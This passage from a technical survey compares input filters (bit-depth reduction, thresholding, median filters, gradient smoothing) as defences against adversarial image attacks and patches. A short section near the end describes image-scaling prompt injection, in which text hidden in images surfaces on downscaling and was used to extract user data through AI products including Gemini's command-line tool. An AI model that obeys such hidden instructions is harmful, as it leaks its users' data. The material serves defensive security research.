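Rounding undid most of the DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner L2 and L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 but few of the FGSM and BIM attacks. The size of the change doesn't explain the difference, because BIM changed pixels by at most 0.008, about 2 grey levels, while the Carlini–Wagner L∞ attack changed them by at least 0.012 and survived less often. A plausible reason is that DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attacks look for the smallest change that works and stop there, so the irregular jumps that rounding adds can easily push the image back to its original class. FGSM and BIM keep raising the loss until they use up their budget or steps.

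Xu and colleagues didn't consider the four-bit and five-bit results good enough for a defence on its own, even against an attacker who doesn't adapt to the filter. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested attackers who do adapt, using BPDA to attack through the filter. Their tests included the case worked through above, with four bits and a budget of 2 grey levels. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 4.2% accuracy under attack without the filter and 6.7% with it.

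### Networks that learn to threshold

Adversarial training on MNIST can lead a network to thresholding without anyone building it in. When Mądry and colleagues inspected their robust MNIST network, they found that it used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so all it did was multiply the image by a constant α. The layer then subtracts a constant β and sets negative results to zero:

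ReLU(αx − β) = max(0, αx − β)

Any pixel darker than β/α gives zero, and one darker than β/α − ε still gives zero after the attack. Unlike the binary filter, this protects only dark pixels, since changes to a pixel brighter than the cutoff still pass through, multiplied by α. But the three copies have different cutoffs, so a later layer could subtract one copy from another to get a response that is flat at both ends.

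Mądry and colleagues then tried to build the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. These included the thresholds, the sparse filters they had found in the second layer, and a strong bias for or against certain digits. A simple PGD attack fooled the resulting models on every test image, so thresholding of this kind was evidently not enough to make the network robust.

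Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Binary thresholding defense against adversarial attacks*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from a similar inspection. They compared what the layers of ordinary and adversarially trained networks compute, decided that thresholding was the key difference, and applied it to the input as a binary filter. On MNIST they measured 99.0% accuracy on clean digits and 91.2% under a white-box PGD attack, slightly better than adversarial training and with much less computation. They also trained new networks on thresholded images from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. On these datasets the defence was weaker than adversarial training, though still faster.

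A threshold leaves PGD no useful loss gradient to follow, so the 91.2% depends on what the attack used instead. Two other groups got lower figures for thresholded MNIST networks with an L∞ budget of 0.3. Chen and colleagues measured 75.4% under BPDA with the threshold in front of an ordinary network, and 80.9% after retraining the network on thresholded digits. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) reports 64%. Differences between the networks may explain part of the gap, but the 91.2% probably overestimates robust accuracy.

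These figures are all still far above the 0% that both groups measured for ordinary networks without the filter, so thresholding protects against L∞ attacks on MNIST even when the attacker knows about it.

### Other ways of measuring the attack

Schott and colleagues tested their thresholded network against several attacks. Some used the loss gradient, treating the threshold in the backward pass as if it left the pixel unchanged. Others estimated the gradient from the network's outputs or used only the predicted label. After each successful attack, they moved every altered pixel either back to its original value or to the cutoff of 0.5. This made the perturbation smaller without changing the filter's output, which depends only on which side of the cutoff each pixel falls.

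For each image, they kept the smallest successful change that any attack found. They tested an ordinary network, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, and their own design, ABS. ABS learns a separate model of what each digit looks like, then chooses the digit whose model best explains the image. Each cell below gives the median size of the smallest successful change, followed by accuracy under attack within the budget.

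| Network | Clean accuracy | L∞, budget 0.3 | L2, budget 1.5 | L0, budget 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.08; 0% | 1.1; 8% | 9; 19% |
| Ordinary design, thresholded | 98.5% | 0.34; 64% | 0.9; 3% | 11; 38% |
| Adversarially trained | 98.8% | 0.34; 88% | 1.4; 35% | 4; 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 0.23; 8% | 2.3; 80% | 22; 78% |
| ABS, thresholded | 99.0% | 0.44; 77% | 1.3; 39% | 36; 82% |

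Thresholding made the ordinary network far harder to fool with L∞ attacks and slightly easier to fool with L2 attacks. The same pattern is clearer in ABS, where thresholding raised accuracy from 8% to 77% under L∞ attacks and roughly halved it under L2 attacks. The thresholded version of ABS also included a small adjustment to its class scores, so thresholding may not account for all of the change.

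The margin rule may explain why L2 attacks do so well. An L2 attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to each pixel already near the cutoff, and thresholding turns any change that crosses the cutoff into a full flip between black and white. Flipping a pure black or white pixel takes a change of 0.5, so an L2 change of 1.5 can flip nine of them, since 9 × 0.5² = 1.5². Grey pixels need much smaller changes. If the 47 or so pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 are spread evenly over that range, their average squared distance from the cutoff is 0.03, and flipping all of them takes an L2 change of only √(47 × 0.03), or about 1.2.

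*Exploring the role of Input and Output Layers of a Deep Neural* (2020) argues from the same rule that an attack on a thresholded image must either fail or leave the image too noisy even for people to read. But the smallest L2 perturbations that Schott and colleagues found that fooled their thresholded network were almost invisible.

Thresholds inside a network can also make it look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median L2 distance above 5 for their robust MNIST network. Schott and colleagues reduced this to 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label, not the gradient. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes another gradient-free attack, based on the observation that the network's first layer only scales and thresholds the image. Under this attack, the robust network did worse than an undefended one in at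 least one respect.

However, the number of thresholding filters a network learns is a poor guide to how serious the problem is. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes training MNIST networks against several norms at once. Adjusting the step sizes of the training attacks reduced the number of these filters and improved accuracy against attacks that use only the predicted label, but across models the number of filters was not consistently related to robustness.

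### How far better cutoffs could help

If evenly spaced levels suit photographs badly, a defender might choose levels that fit the data. In a simple example from Chen and colleagues, each image is a single pixel, with a value near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other. Thresholding at 0.5 turns both classes white, but using the levels 0.6 and 1 would separate them perfectly.

They built such palettes in two ways. One repeatedly picks the most common colour in the training images and discards all colours close to it. The other is k-medoids, a standard clustering method that looks for representative colours with a small total distance to all the rest. The filter then replaces each pixel's colour with the nearest one in the palette.

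Neither method protected CIFAR-10 classifiers much. With 300 colours from the first method, an ordinary network had 91.3% accuracy on clean images and 7.6% under a BPDA attack of 2 grey levels. Reducing the palette to 50 colours raised accuracy under attack to 12.5% but cut clean accuracy to 67.7%. Retraining on the filtered images gave 89.7% clean accuracy and 37.1% under attack, though the usual attack budget for CIFAR-10 is 8 grey levels rather than 2.

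Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but more grey pixels. Thresholding to two levels cut its clean accuracy from 91.2% to 77.2%, and accuracy under attack was 38.1% with an L∞ budget of 0.1, a third of the MNIST budget. MNIST must therefore be easy to defend partly because of its pixel values, and not only because of its colour format or image size.

Chen and colleagues worked out what that is in an idealised model. Every pixel has one of k true colours plus a little noise. The true colours are at least Γ apart and the noise is at most Γ/8. Suppose the defender's palette matches each true colour to within ν, and the attacker may move each pixel by up to 5ν. The distances are then:

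- From the attacked pixel to its own palette colour: at most Γ/8 + 5ν + ν.
- From the attacked pixel to any other palette colour: at least Γ − Γ/8 − 5ν − ν.

The second distance is larger whenever Γ > 16ν. In that case every pixel goes to the right palette colour, and the only remaining error is the palette's own, which is at most ν. A classifier that tolerates errors of size ν therefore becomes safe against attacks five times as large.

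The same reasoning can prove that a particular image is safe. If the classifier gives the right label for every combination of palette colours that the pixels could reach within the budget, no attack within that budget can succeed. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, Chen and colleagues certified 96.4% of 10,000 MNIST test images in this way, compared with 94.2% for the best earlier method they cite. At 0.15 the share fell to 69.0%, and at 0.3 to 4.3%. The other images aren't necessarily vulnerable. The number of combinations doubles with every pixel that can flip, and at 0.3 nearly all the images had more than 2²⁵, too many to check.

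Chen and colleagues count about 47 pixels that an attacker can flip in the median MNIST image, which matches the 6% from *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. The classifier can therefore receive 2⁴⁷ possible inputs, compared with 300²⁷⁶, or about 10⁶⁸⁴, for a CIFAR-10 image with a 300-colour palette. The CIFAR-10 training images contain some 4 million distinct colours, and Chen and colleagues saw no clearly separate clusters when they plotted samples of them.

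Without such clusters, a few widely spaced colours are hard for the attacker to switch between but lose information that the classifier needs. Keeping that information takes many closely spaced colours, which are easy to switch between. Chen and colleagues argue that an ordinary network makes this worse because images with different predicted labels lie very close together around almost every input, so an attacker who can reach many filtered versions of an image will probably find at least one that gets the wrong label. This argument is heuristic and assumes a fragile classifier behind the filter. It applies equally to thermometer encoding, a defence that represents each pixel by the list of levels it exceeds, since that also rounds the pixel first.

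### Images built around the cutoff

Even on MNIST, ignoring changes that stay on one side of the cutoff can cause errors. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows pairs of digits that people label differently but that thresholding makes identical. For example, an attacker could add strokes to a 3 at an intensity of 0.49, so that a person sees an 8 with some fainter lines. Thresholding removes the strokes, and the classifier labels the image a 3 with high confidence. The usual measure counts this as robustness because the label stayed the same when pixels changed by less than 0.5.

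Thresholding can also create a digit that a person can't see in the original image. Xu and colleagues describe a grey square, with every pixel at 0.49 or 0.51, that the filter turns into a digit. Varying the cutoff at random would make such an image harder to construct. An attacker who starts from a pure black-and-white digit has to change pixels by as much as 0.51 to produce the square, well above the usual MNIST limit of 0.3. But a real attacker doesn't have to start from a digit, and Xu and colleagues don't recommend thresholding as a defence on its own.

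## When does median filtering undo a perturbation?

Thresholding fails against attackers who make large changes to a few pixels. A median filter removes changes of this kind well, because a few extreme values hardly affect the middle value of a window. It is much less reliable when the attacker changes every pixel slightly.

### A majority of the window decides

A 3 × 3 median filter sorts the nine intensities in the window and outputs the fifth. Suppose a nearly uniform patch of grey has these values:

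0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, **0.50**, 0.51, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53

The median is 0.50. If an attacker turns one of the 0.50 pixels white, the sorted values become:

0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, **0.51**, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 1.00

The median rises by only 0.01, to 0.51. The output of a mean filter, which averages the nine values, would rise by a ninth of the attacker's change, from 0.504 to 0.56.

An attacker who controls four pixels in a nine-pixel window can't push the filter's output above the brightest clean pixel. At least five of the nine values are greater than or equal to the median, so at least one of these must be clean. By the same argument, the output can't fall below the darkest clean pixel. An attacker who controls five pixels can choose the output by setting all five to the same value. In general, a window with an odd number n of pixels tolerates up to (n − 1)/2 corrupted pixels.

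Median filtering protects flat areas better than edges, where the clean pixels range from dark to bright. If a white pixel lies next to a straight edge between white and black, the 3×3 window around it holds six white pixels and three black ones. An attacker needs to blacken only two of the white pixels to turn the output black.

It also matters how the attacker arranges the altered pixels. On a flat background, a 3 × 3 median filter has these effects on a solid square of corrupted pixels:

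- A 2 × 2 square disappears, because no window contains more than four of its pixels.
- A 3 × 3 square shrinks to a cross of five pixels.
- A larger square loses only its four corner pixels.

The same rule applies to image detail. A line one pixel wide fills three of the nine pixels in a 3 × 3 window, so the filter deletes it, while a line two pixels wide fills six and survives. A 5 × 5 window deletes both. This may be one reason Osadchy and colleagues' 5 × 5 median filter did so much worse than thresholding on handwritten digits, which have thin strokes.

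Xu and colleagues point out that L0 attacks resemble salt-and-pepper noise because an attacker who may change only a few pixels gains most by changing each one a lot. In their experiments, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attacks altered about 5% to 6% of the pixels on MNIST, 2% on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.5% on ImageNet. If 6% of pixels were corrupted at random, fewer than one 3 × 3 window in 10,000 would contain five corrupted pixels. Attackers don't choose pixels at random, so the actual share of such windows may be higher.

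### Small changes to every pixel

Unlike thresholding, a median filter never enlarges an L∞ perturbation. If an attacker changes each of the nine pixels in the window by up to ε, the median moves by at most ε. Raising all nine values by ε raises the median by ε, and raising some of them by less can't raise it further. The same holds for lowering them.

Median filtering often fails to shrink a perturbation. If the attacker shifts every pixel in the window by ε in the same direction, the median also shifts by ε. In a flat region, this happens even when the directions differ. Suppose every clean pixel in a 3×3 window has the value v and the attacker changes each one to v + ε or v − ε. The filter outputs whichever of these values occurs at least five times, so the error is still ε.

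If the signs are independent and equally likely, a pixel keeps its own sign when at least four of its eight neighbours share it. The probability of this is

½ + ½ × C(8, 4)/2⁸ = ½ + 35/256 ≈ 0.637

so the filter keeps the sign about 64% of the time and reverses it about 36% of the time. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, each pixel with the sign the attacker chose raises the score and each reversed one lowers it by the same amount. The share of the attacker's push that survives is therefore 0.637 − 0.363, or about 27%.

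For a flat image at Inception v3's input size and a perturbation of one grey level, median filtering reduces the rise in the score from 1,052m to about 288m, where m is the size of each weight. That is still far more than random noise of the same strength would cause. An attacker can make up for the loss by making the perturbation about 3.7 times as large.

A mean filter does better here. Each output contains a ninth of the pixel's own change, while its neighbours' changes cancel on average, so about 11% of the push survives. Other arrangements of signs give different results, again in a flat region:

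| Signs of the changes | Push surviving a 3 × 3 median | Push surviving a 3 × 3 mean |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 100% | 100% |
| Independent | 27% | 11% |
| Checkerboard | 100% | 11% |
| Alternating stripes, one pixel wide | −100% | −33% |
| Alternating stripes, two pixels wide | 100% | 33% |

A checkerboard perturbation passes through a 3×3 median filter unchanged because each window contains five pixels with the same sign as its centre (the centre and the four corners) and four with the opposite sign. With stripes one pixel wide, only three of the nine pixels share the centre's sign, so the filter flips the sign of every change and the perturbation lowers the score it was meant to raise.

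The result for independent signs is probably the most relevant to an oblivious attack on an ordinary network, because such a pattern spreads evenly over all frequencies, much like the perturbations Yin and colleagues measured. Perturbations against adversarially trained networks vary more slowly across the image, so they have larger areas of one sign, which a median filter preserves.

The texture in most photographs doesn't necessarily help the filter. If the nine clean values all differ from each other by more than 2ε, the attack can't change their order. The same pixel then supplies the median before and after the attack, and its change of ε remains after filtering. If that pixel is a neighbour, its perturbation may have a different sign from the one the attacker wanted at the centre, so some of the attack's effect still cancels.

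### Median filters in the feature-squeezing tests

Xu and colleagues tested median filters against the same eleven oblivious attacks they had used to test thresholding and rounding. They used windows of 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 pixels and filled missing pixels at the border by mirroring the image. A 2 × 2 window has two middle values, and they took the larger.

The table gives accuracy after filtering, with two figures for attacks that had two targets. Without a filter, average accuracy on the attacked images was 13.0% on MNIST, 2.3% on CIFAR-10 and 2.8% on ImageNet.

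| Attack | MNIST, 2 × 2 | MNIST, 3 × 3 | CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 | ImageNet, 2 × 2 | ImageNet, 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61% | 59% | 38% | 22% | 33% |
| BIM | 16% | 14% | 56% | 28% | 41% |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 70%, 55% | 43%, 46% | 84%, 86% | 75%, 81% | 73%, 76% |
| DeepFool | – | – | 83% | 72% | 66% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 51%, 35% | 51%, 53% | 87%, 83% | 81%, 84% | 77%, 79% |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 39%, 36% | 67%, 59% | 88%, 85% | 85%, 85% | 81%, 79% |
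| JSMA | 62%, 56% | 82%, 79% | 84%, 76% | – | – |
| Average over attacks | 48.1% | 55.3% | 77.3% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| Clean images | 99.3% | 99.0% | 89.3% | 65.4% | 62.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the 2 × 2 median filter raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner L0 attacks from 0% to 85–88%. Rounding to four bits reached only 7–10%, and non-local means, a filter that averages similar regions from a wider area, reached 11%. The median filter's advantage over both is much smaller for the L2 and L∞ versions of the attack, so its resistance to outliers seems to matter.

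The 3 × 3 window did better than the 2 × 2 window against L0 attacks on MNIST, probably because of how the 2 × 2 filter breaks ties. It takes the larger of the two middle values, so two bright pixels out of four make the output bright. Ink in MNIST is stored as bright pixels, so an attacker adding ink to an empty background needs only two pixels in a 2 × 2 window, compared with five in a 3 × 3 window. On photographs, the attacks altered so few pixels that the smaller window was enough, and it lost less detail.

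Xu and colleagues' filter was much less effective against FGSM, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 15% to 38%. As with rounding, the reason may be that FGSM doesn't stop at the smallest change that works, so the part of the perturbation that survives filtering may still be enough to cause a misclassification. BIM's changes on CIFAR-10 were half as large as FGSM's, which fits the filter's higher accuracy against BIM, 56%.

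This pattern doesn't hold in every experiment. On ImageNet, the 5 × 5 median filter tested by Osadchy and colleagues corrected FGSM images far more often than images from Szegedy and colleagues' attack, which searches for a minimal change. The experiments differed in network, window size and attack settings, and how far an attack pushes an image past the class boundary may matter more than which algorithm it uses.

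The filter also lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.84% to 89.29%, which is about five or six more errors per hundred images.

A short companion paper, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), used more images but only the Carlini–Wagner attacks. It took the first 1,000 test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and applied the 2 × 2 median filter. The filter cut the rate at which the attacks reached their target label from nearly 100% to between 1.1% and 5.7%.

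An attacked image can miss the target label and still be misclassified. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the attacked images after filtering was 66–71%. But this network was weaker to begin with, and the filter reduced its accuracy on clean images from 78.3% to 73.0%. The attacks therefore lowered accuracy by only about 2 to 7 percentage points more than filtering alone did.

On MNIST, accuracy under the targeted L0 attack was 75.8%, about twice the figure in the longer paper. The short paper mostly used the attacks' default settings, while the longer one adjusted them to produce confident errors. That may explain the gap, because a more confident error is more likely to remain after the filter removes part of the perturbation. In both papers, the attacker didn't know about the filter.

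### Filters made for impulse noise

The ordinary median filter replaces every pixel, including the clean ones. Some other filters for impulse noise (isolated extreme values) first identify suspicious pixels and replace only those. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and Smolka (2021), in *Defending against sparse adversarial attacks using impulsive noise reduction filters*, tested a set of recent impulse-noise filters on German traffic signs and found that they gave high robustness to sparse attacks without significantly reducing accuracy on unaltered signs.

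Median filters have also been described as universal, because using one requires no knowledge of the attack or the classifier. A defender can place one in front of any classifier, but it may not remove the perturbation from an L∞ attack, because such an attack produces few outliers.

*Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that JPEG compression and principal component analysis (PCA) are poorly suited to defending against sparse attacks. Both methods describe an image as a weighted sum of patterns, and PCA keeps only the main patterns of variation in a set of images. One extreme pixel can alter many of the weights, so discarding some of them tends to spread the error instead of removing it.

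Adversarial training against another norm is no substitute either, as Schott and colleagues' L0 attacks on MNIST showed. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) likewise reports that adversarial training alone fails against L0 attacks on MNIST and CIFAR. It uses Sparse-RS, a newer and stronger attack than those Xu and colleagues tested, so the median filter's 85–88% may overstate its resistance even to oblivious L0 attacks.

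### Several adversarial patches at once

An adversarial patch also changes a limited number of pixels, but they are all in one block. A patch covering 1% of a 224 × 224 image is about 22 pixels wide. Windows of 3 × 3 or even 7 × 7 pixels can fit entirely inside it, and where they do, a plain median filter has no clean pixels to choose from.

Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, combined a more elaborate median filter with a vision transformer to defend against several patches at once. Their starting point is the vector median. This treats a colour pixel as one point with three coordinates and picks the pixel in the window whose total distance to the others is smallest:

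x̂ = the xᵢ in the window that minimises Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

Filtering the three colour channels separately can produce a colour that none of the pixels had, and the vector median avoids this. Khanal and colleagues' version lets the output be any colour and gives more weight to neighbours that resemble the centre pixel, lie close to it, or score highly on a map of what the model attends to. The filter runs with windows of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels, then averages the three results, giving more weight to those that agree better with their surroundings.

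The system then makes many copies of the filtered image, each showing only one strip or block, and the transformer classifies every copy. A small patch appears in only some of the copies, so the predictions from the others can outvote the ones it affects. Smoothed-ViT, an earlier defence, does the same without the filter.

Khanal and colleagues tested both on ImageNet, placing patches in the corners of the images. They made the patches with LaVAN, a method that computes small areas of visible adversarial noise.

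| Patches | Filtered-ViT, robust | Smoothed-ViT, robust | Filtered-ViT, clean | Smoothed-ViT, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 1% of the image | 53.2% | 43.8% | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| Two, 1% each | 51.9% | 42.5% | 84.2% | 76.6% |
| Three, 1% each | 48.4% | 39.9% | 82.5% | 71.3% |
| Four, 1% each | 46.3% | 31.2% | 79.8% | 63.3% |
| One, 4% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 67.5% | 64.7% |

Filtered-ViT's robust accuracy was 15.1 percentage points higher than Smoothed-ViT's against four small patches, but only 1.4 points higher against one patch of the same total area. A local filter should do better against small patches, because it has more clean pixels to draw on around them than inside a large one. In a separate comparison, using only the 5 × 5 window instead of a range of sizes cut robust accuracy from 51.7% to 45.6%, the largest loss from any single simplification.

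These accuracies aren't directly comparable with those in other experiments. Khanal and colleagues calculate them from the copies that show only part of the image, and even the clean accuracy changes with the number and size of the patches.

The filter also complicates the guarantee behind the vote, which assumes that a patch affects only the copies in which it appears. Filtering the image first lets the patch influence pixels up to three places beyond its border, and possibly further if it changes the map of what the model attends to. Khanal and colleagues don't report an attack designed to get through the filter, so robust accuracy against an attacker who knows about it may be lower than they report.

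### Repairing images before downscaling

Median filtering works particularly well against another attack, which exploits image scaling. Most classifiers accept images of one fixed size, so a system usually shrinks a photograph before classifying it. Some scaling algorithms use only a small part of the original. For example, when nearest-neighbour scaling shrinks an image from 672 × 672 to 224 × 224 pixels, it copies only one pixel out of every nine.

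An attacker can change what an image shows after scaling by rewriting only the pixels that the scaling algorithm reads. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a person sees a cat in the full-size image, but the scaled version shows a dog. The classifier correctly labels the scaled image as a dog, so the attack doesn't depend on any weakness in the classifier.

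If β is the factor by which the image shrinks in each direction and σ is the width of the area the algorithm reads for each output pixel, the share of pixels that matter is at most

(σ/β)²

Nearest-neighbour scaling has σ = 1, so the change occupies 1/9 of the pixels when β = 3 and 1/100 when β = 10. The attacker can therefore hide it more easily in larger images.

The altered pixels look like sparse noise to a viewer, and the defender knows exactly where they are. Quiring and colleagues take each pixel that the scaling algorithm will use and replace it with the median of a surrounding window, 2β pixels wide and high. They exclude the other pixels that the algorithm will use from the median. An ordinary scaling attack changes only pixels that the algorithm uses, so the median comes entirely from clean ones.

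In tests on ImageNet photographs with VGG19, a standard image classifier, the repair stopped every attack and recovered the original prediction for 99.6–100% of attacked images, counting a match anywhere among the five most likely labels. Copying a random pixel from the window instead takes less computation, but it recovered the prediction for 88.1–97.7% of images. Area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block, also blocked the attacks, but it left faint traces of the altered pixels, and the classifier didn't always return to the original label.

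Quiring and colleagues then tested the repair against an adaptive attacker, who changes the surrounding pixels until their median equals the planted value. The repair worked until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window. Changing even 20% left clear marks, and most participants in a user study noticed the hidden image.

### Smaller changes get through the repair

These adaptive tests assumed that the attacker wanted to replace the whole picture. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, instead used the scaling step to hide an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which needs only slight changes in the scaled image. A median offers much less resistance to those. Consider this window:

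0.44, 0.46, 0.48, 0.49, **0.50**, 0.51, 0.52, 0.54, 0.56

A median filter makes an attacker alter the input heavily to shift the output far, but a small shift can still be made by altering a few pixels. To move the median from 0.50 to 0.90, an attacker must raise five pixels to 0.90, a total change of 1.87. Moving it to 0.51 only requires raising the pixel with the median value by 0.01. Moving the mean by 0.01 takes a total change of 0.09. The perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that does this raises all nine pixels by 0.01, and its norm is three times that of the single-pixel change.

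Gao and colleagues used two black-box attacks, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, which see only the predicted label. Both repeatedly move an image in a promising direction and check whether the label changes. A median filter slows these attacks because its output often stays the same when a pixel's value changes. In the window (1, 2, 3), for instance, raising the 2 raises the median only until it reaches 3. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the median with a weighted average of the central values when choosing a direction, and kept the real filter in the system under attack.

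The table gives success rates on 1,000 ImageNet photographs after 20,000 queries per image. The L2 budget was 1.0 after division by the scaling factor, which makes perturbations of large and small images comparable.

| System under attack | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, no scaling | 53.0% | 51.6% |
| Scaling without repair | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Scaling with median repair, direction not adapted to the median | 34.0% | 34.4% |
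| Scaling with median repair, adapted direction | 67.0% | 59.4% |

The repaired system looked safer than the classifier alone under the unadapted attack. The repair also removed part of the extra weakness that scaling creates under the adapted attack, but the system was still easier to fool than a classifier that received small images directly.

The random filter was more robust. On average over its random choices, it gives every pixel in a window equal weight, so the attacker can't concentrate the perturbation in a few influential pixels. Gao and colleagues couldn't use the scaling step to improve their attacks against it, even with full access to the system. However, in Quiring and colleagues' tests, the random filter preserved the predictions on only 89.1–98.0% of unaltered images, compared with 98.9–99.6% for the median filter.

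### Later work on scaling attacks

Median repair can also detect attacks that replace the whole picture. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, compared each image with its repaired version and flagged those that differed too much. This correctly classified 99.8% of images as attacked or clean. When the attack changed only a small corner of the scaled image, accuracy fell to 50.2%, no better than guessing, because most of the image still matched. Comparing the two versions region by region raised accuracy to about 76%.

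*Adversarial RAW* (2022) attacks the unprocessed data from a camera's sensor. It tests median filtering on this data and concludes that such filters aren't necessarily reliable, because a defence must restore the altered points without damaging the clean ones that carry the image's content.

More recent scaling attacks target models that read both images and text. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits hid written instructions in images. People couldn't see the text at full size, but it appeared when the system shrank the image. The firm used these instructions to extract a user's data through several products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) used the model's responses to refine similar hidden instructions, and reported an 84.5% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

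Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used an image generator to blend text into textured scenes such as foliage or woven cloth. Four commercial models failed to read the text at 512 × 512 pixels but read it 58.75% of the time on average at 64 × 64. The rate fell to 6.85% at 224 × 224, so the attack depends on shrinking the image drastically.

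A median filter probably removes little of this kind of text. The text has to survive the averaging of many neighbouring pixels, so it must lie in the picture's broad light and dark areas, which a median filter with a small window preserves. Zhao and colleagues found that five general-purpose image transformations gave little protection. Checking whether the model read the image consistently at several sizes worked better, cutting the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. In a separate test where attackers had one round to adapt to the check, it cut the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%.

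## Can image gradients locate and suppress an adversarial patch?

A median filter with a small window has no clean pixels to use inside an adversarial patch, so a defender may do better to find the patch and black it out. Patches from the standard attacks usually contain many abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which show up clearly in a map of image gradients. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) introduced a filter that darkens the regions with the largest gradients. It worked very well against attacks that ignored it, but a later attack that took it into account reduced accuracy to 14% or less.

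### How the filter works

Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) has four steps:

1. At each pixel, compute the horizontal change in intensity, dₓ, and the vertical change, d_y, and combine them into a gradient magnitude m = √(dₓ² + d_y²).
2. Rescale the magnitudes so that the smallest in the image becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Call the result g.
3. Divide the map of g into blocks of 15 × 15 pixels that overlap by 5 pixels. Wherever a block's average is 0.1 or less, set g to 0.
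4. Replace each pixel intensity x with x(1 − λg), where λ sets the strength of the filter and λg may not exceed 1.

Suppose a pixel has intensity 0.8, its horizontal neighbour has 0.4 and its vertical neighbour has 0.8. The gradient magnitude is 0.4. If magnitudes in the image run from 0 to 1, g is also 0.4. With λ = 2.3, the strongest setting that Naseer and colleagues tested, λg is 0.92, so the new intensity is 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064, which is almost black. Any pixel with g above about 0.43 turns completely black. However, a pixel in a block with a low average g keeps its original intensity, which is 0.8 in this example.

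Step 3 thresholds the average roughness of a block, not the brightness of a pixel. This spares most ordinary outlines. A straight edge of the highest contrast marks one line of 15 pixels in a block of 225, so the average is only 0.07 and the filter doesn't change the edge. Without this step, the filter would darken every outline in the image and lower accuracy on clean photographs.

### Results against oblivious attacks

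Naseer and colleagues tested LGS and several other filters on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using Inception v3. Their main attack was LaVAN, which computes each patch for one image, position and target label. They placed the patches at random near the borders, where they were least likely to hide the object.

They also used the kind of patch that Brown and colleagues had printed as a sticker. The patch covered about 10% of each image, and they chose 1,000 images that the network labelled "toaster" with at least 90% confidence. They apparently pasted the patch into the image files instead of photographing a printed copy.

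The table gives accuracy after filtering.

| Filter | Clean | LaVAN, 2% of image | LaVAN, 3% | LaVAN, 4% | Printable patch, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61% | 11.00% | 2.79% | 0.78% | 0% |
| LGS, λ = 2.3 | 71.05% | 70.90% | 69.84% | 69.37% | 90.5% |
| LGS, λ = 1.5 | 72.72% | 67.68% | 64.13% | 55.67% | – |
| Digital watermarking | 52.77% | 67.70% | 66.19% | 64.57% | 80% |
| Median, 3 × 3 | 70.59% | 63.90% | 62.15% | 59.81% | 49.1% |
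| Bilateral | 65.70% | 61.53% | 58.70% | 55.59% | – |
| Gaussian blur | 61.75% | 59.52% | 57.68% | 55.29% | – |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.04% | 45.00% | 33.72% | 22.04% | 45% |
| Total variation minimisation | 70.21% | 14.48% | 4.64% | 1.73% | 1% |
| Bit-depth reduction, 3 bits | 72.83% | 13.4% | 3.89% | 1.25% | 0% |
| Bit-depth reduction, 1 bit | 39.85% | 25.93% | 15.14% | 9.73% | – |

With LGS at full strength, a patch covering 2% of the image barely changed accuracy, though the filter lowered accuracy on clean images by about 4.6 percentage points. Rounding pixel values to between one and three bits left accuracy at 13–26%. This fits the margin rule for thresholding, because an attacker who can set a patch's pixels freely can push any of them across a cutoff. Total variation minimisation, which smooths an image by reducing the differences between neighbouring pixels, did about as badly as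 rounding.

The median filter's 63.90% is surprising, since most of its windows inside a 42 × 42 patch contain only the attacker's pixels. A likely reason is that LaVAN patches are fragile. Naseer and colleagues note that such a patch loses its effect if it moves even slightly, so rearranging its pixels a little may also disable it. Brown and colleagues designed their patch to survive rotation and rescaling, and the median filter restored the correct label on only 49.1% of the images containing it. Their patch was also larger, which may explain part of the difference.

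Despite its name, digital watermarking uses the loss gradient to find the region that most influences the classifier, and then masks it. On an attacked image that region is usually the patch, but on a clean image it is often the object itself, so the defence did worse on clean images than on attacked ones.

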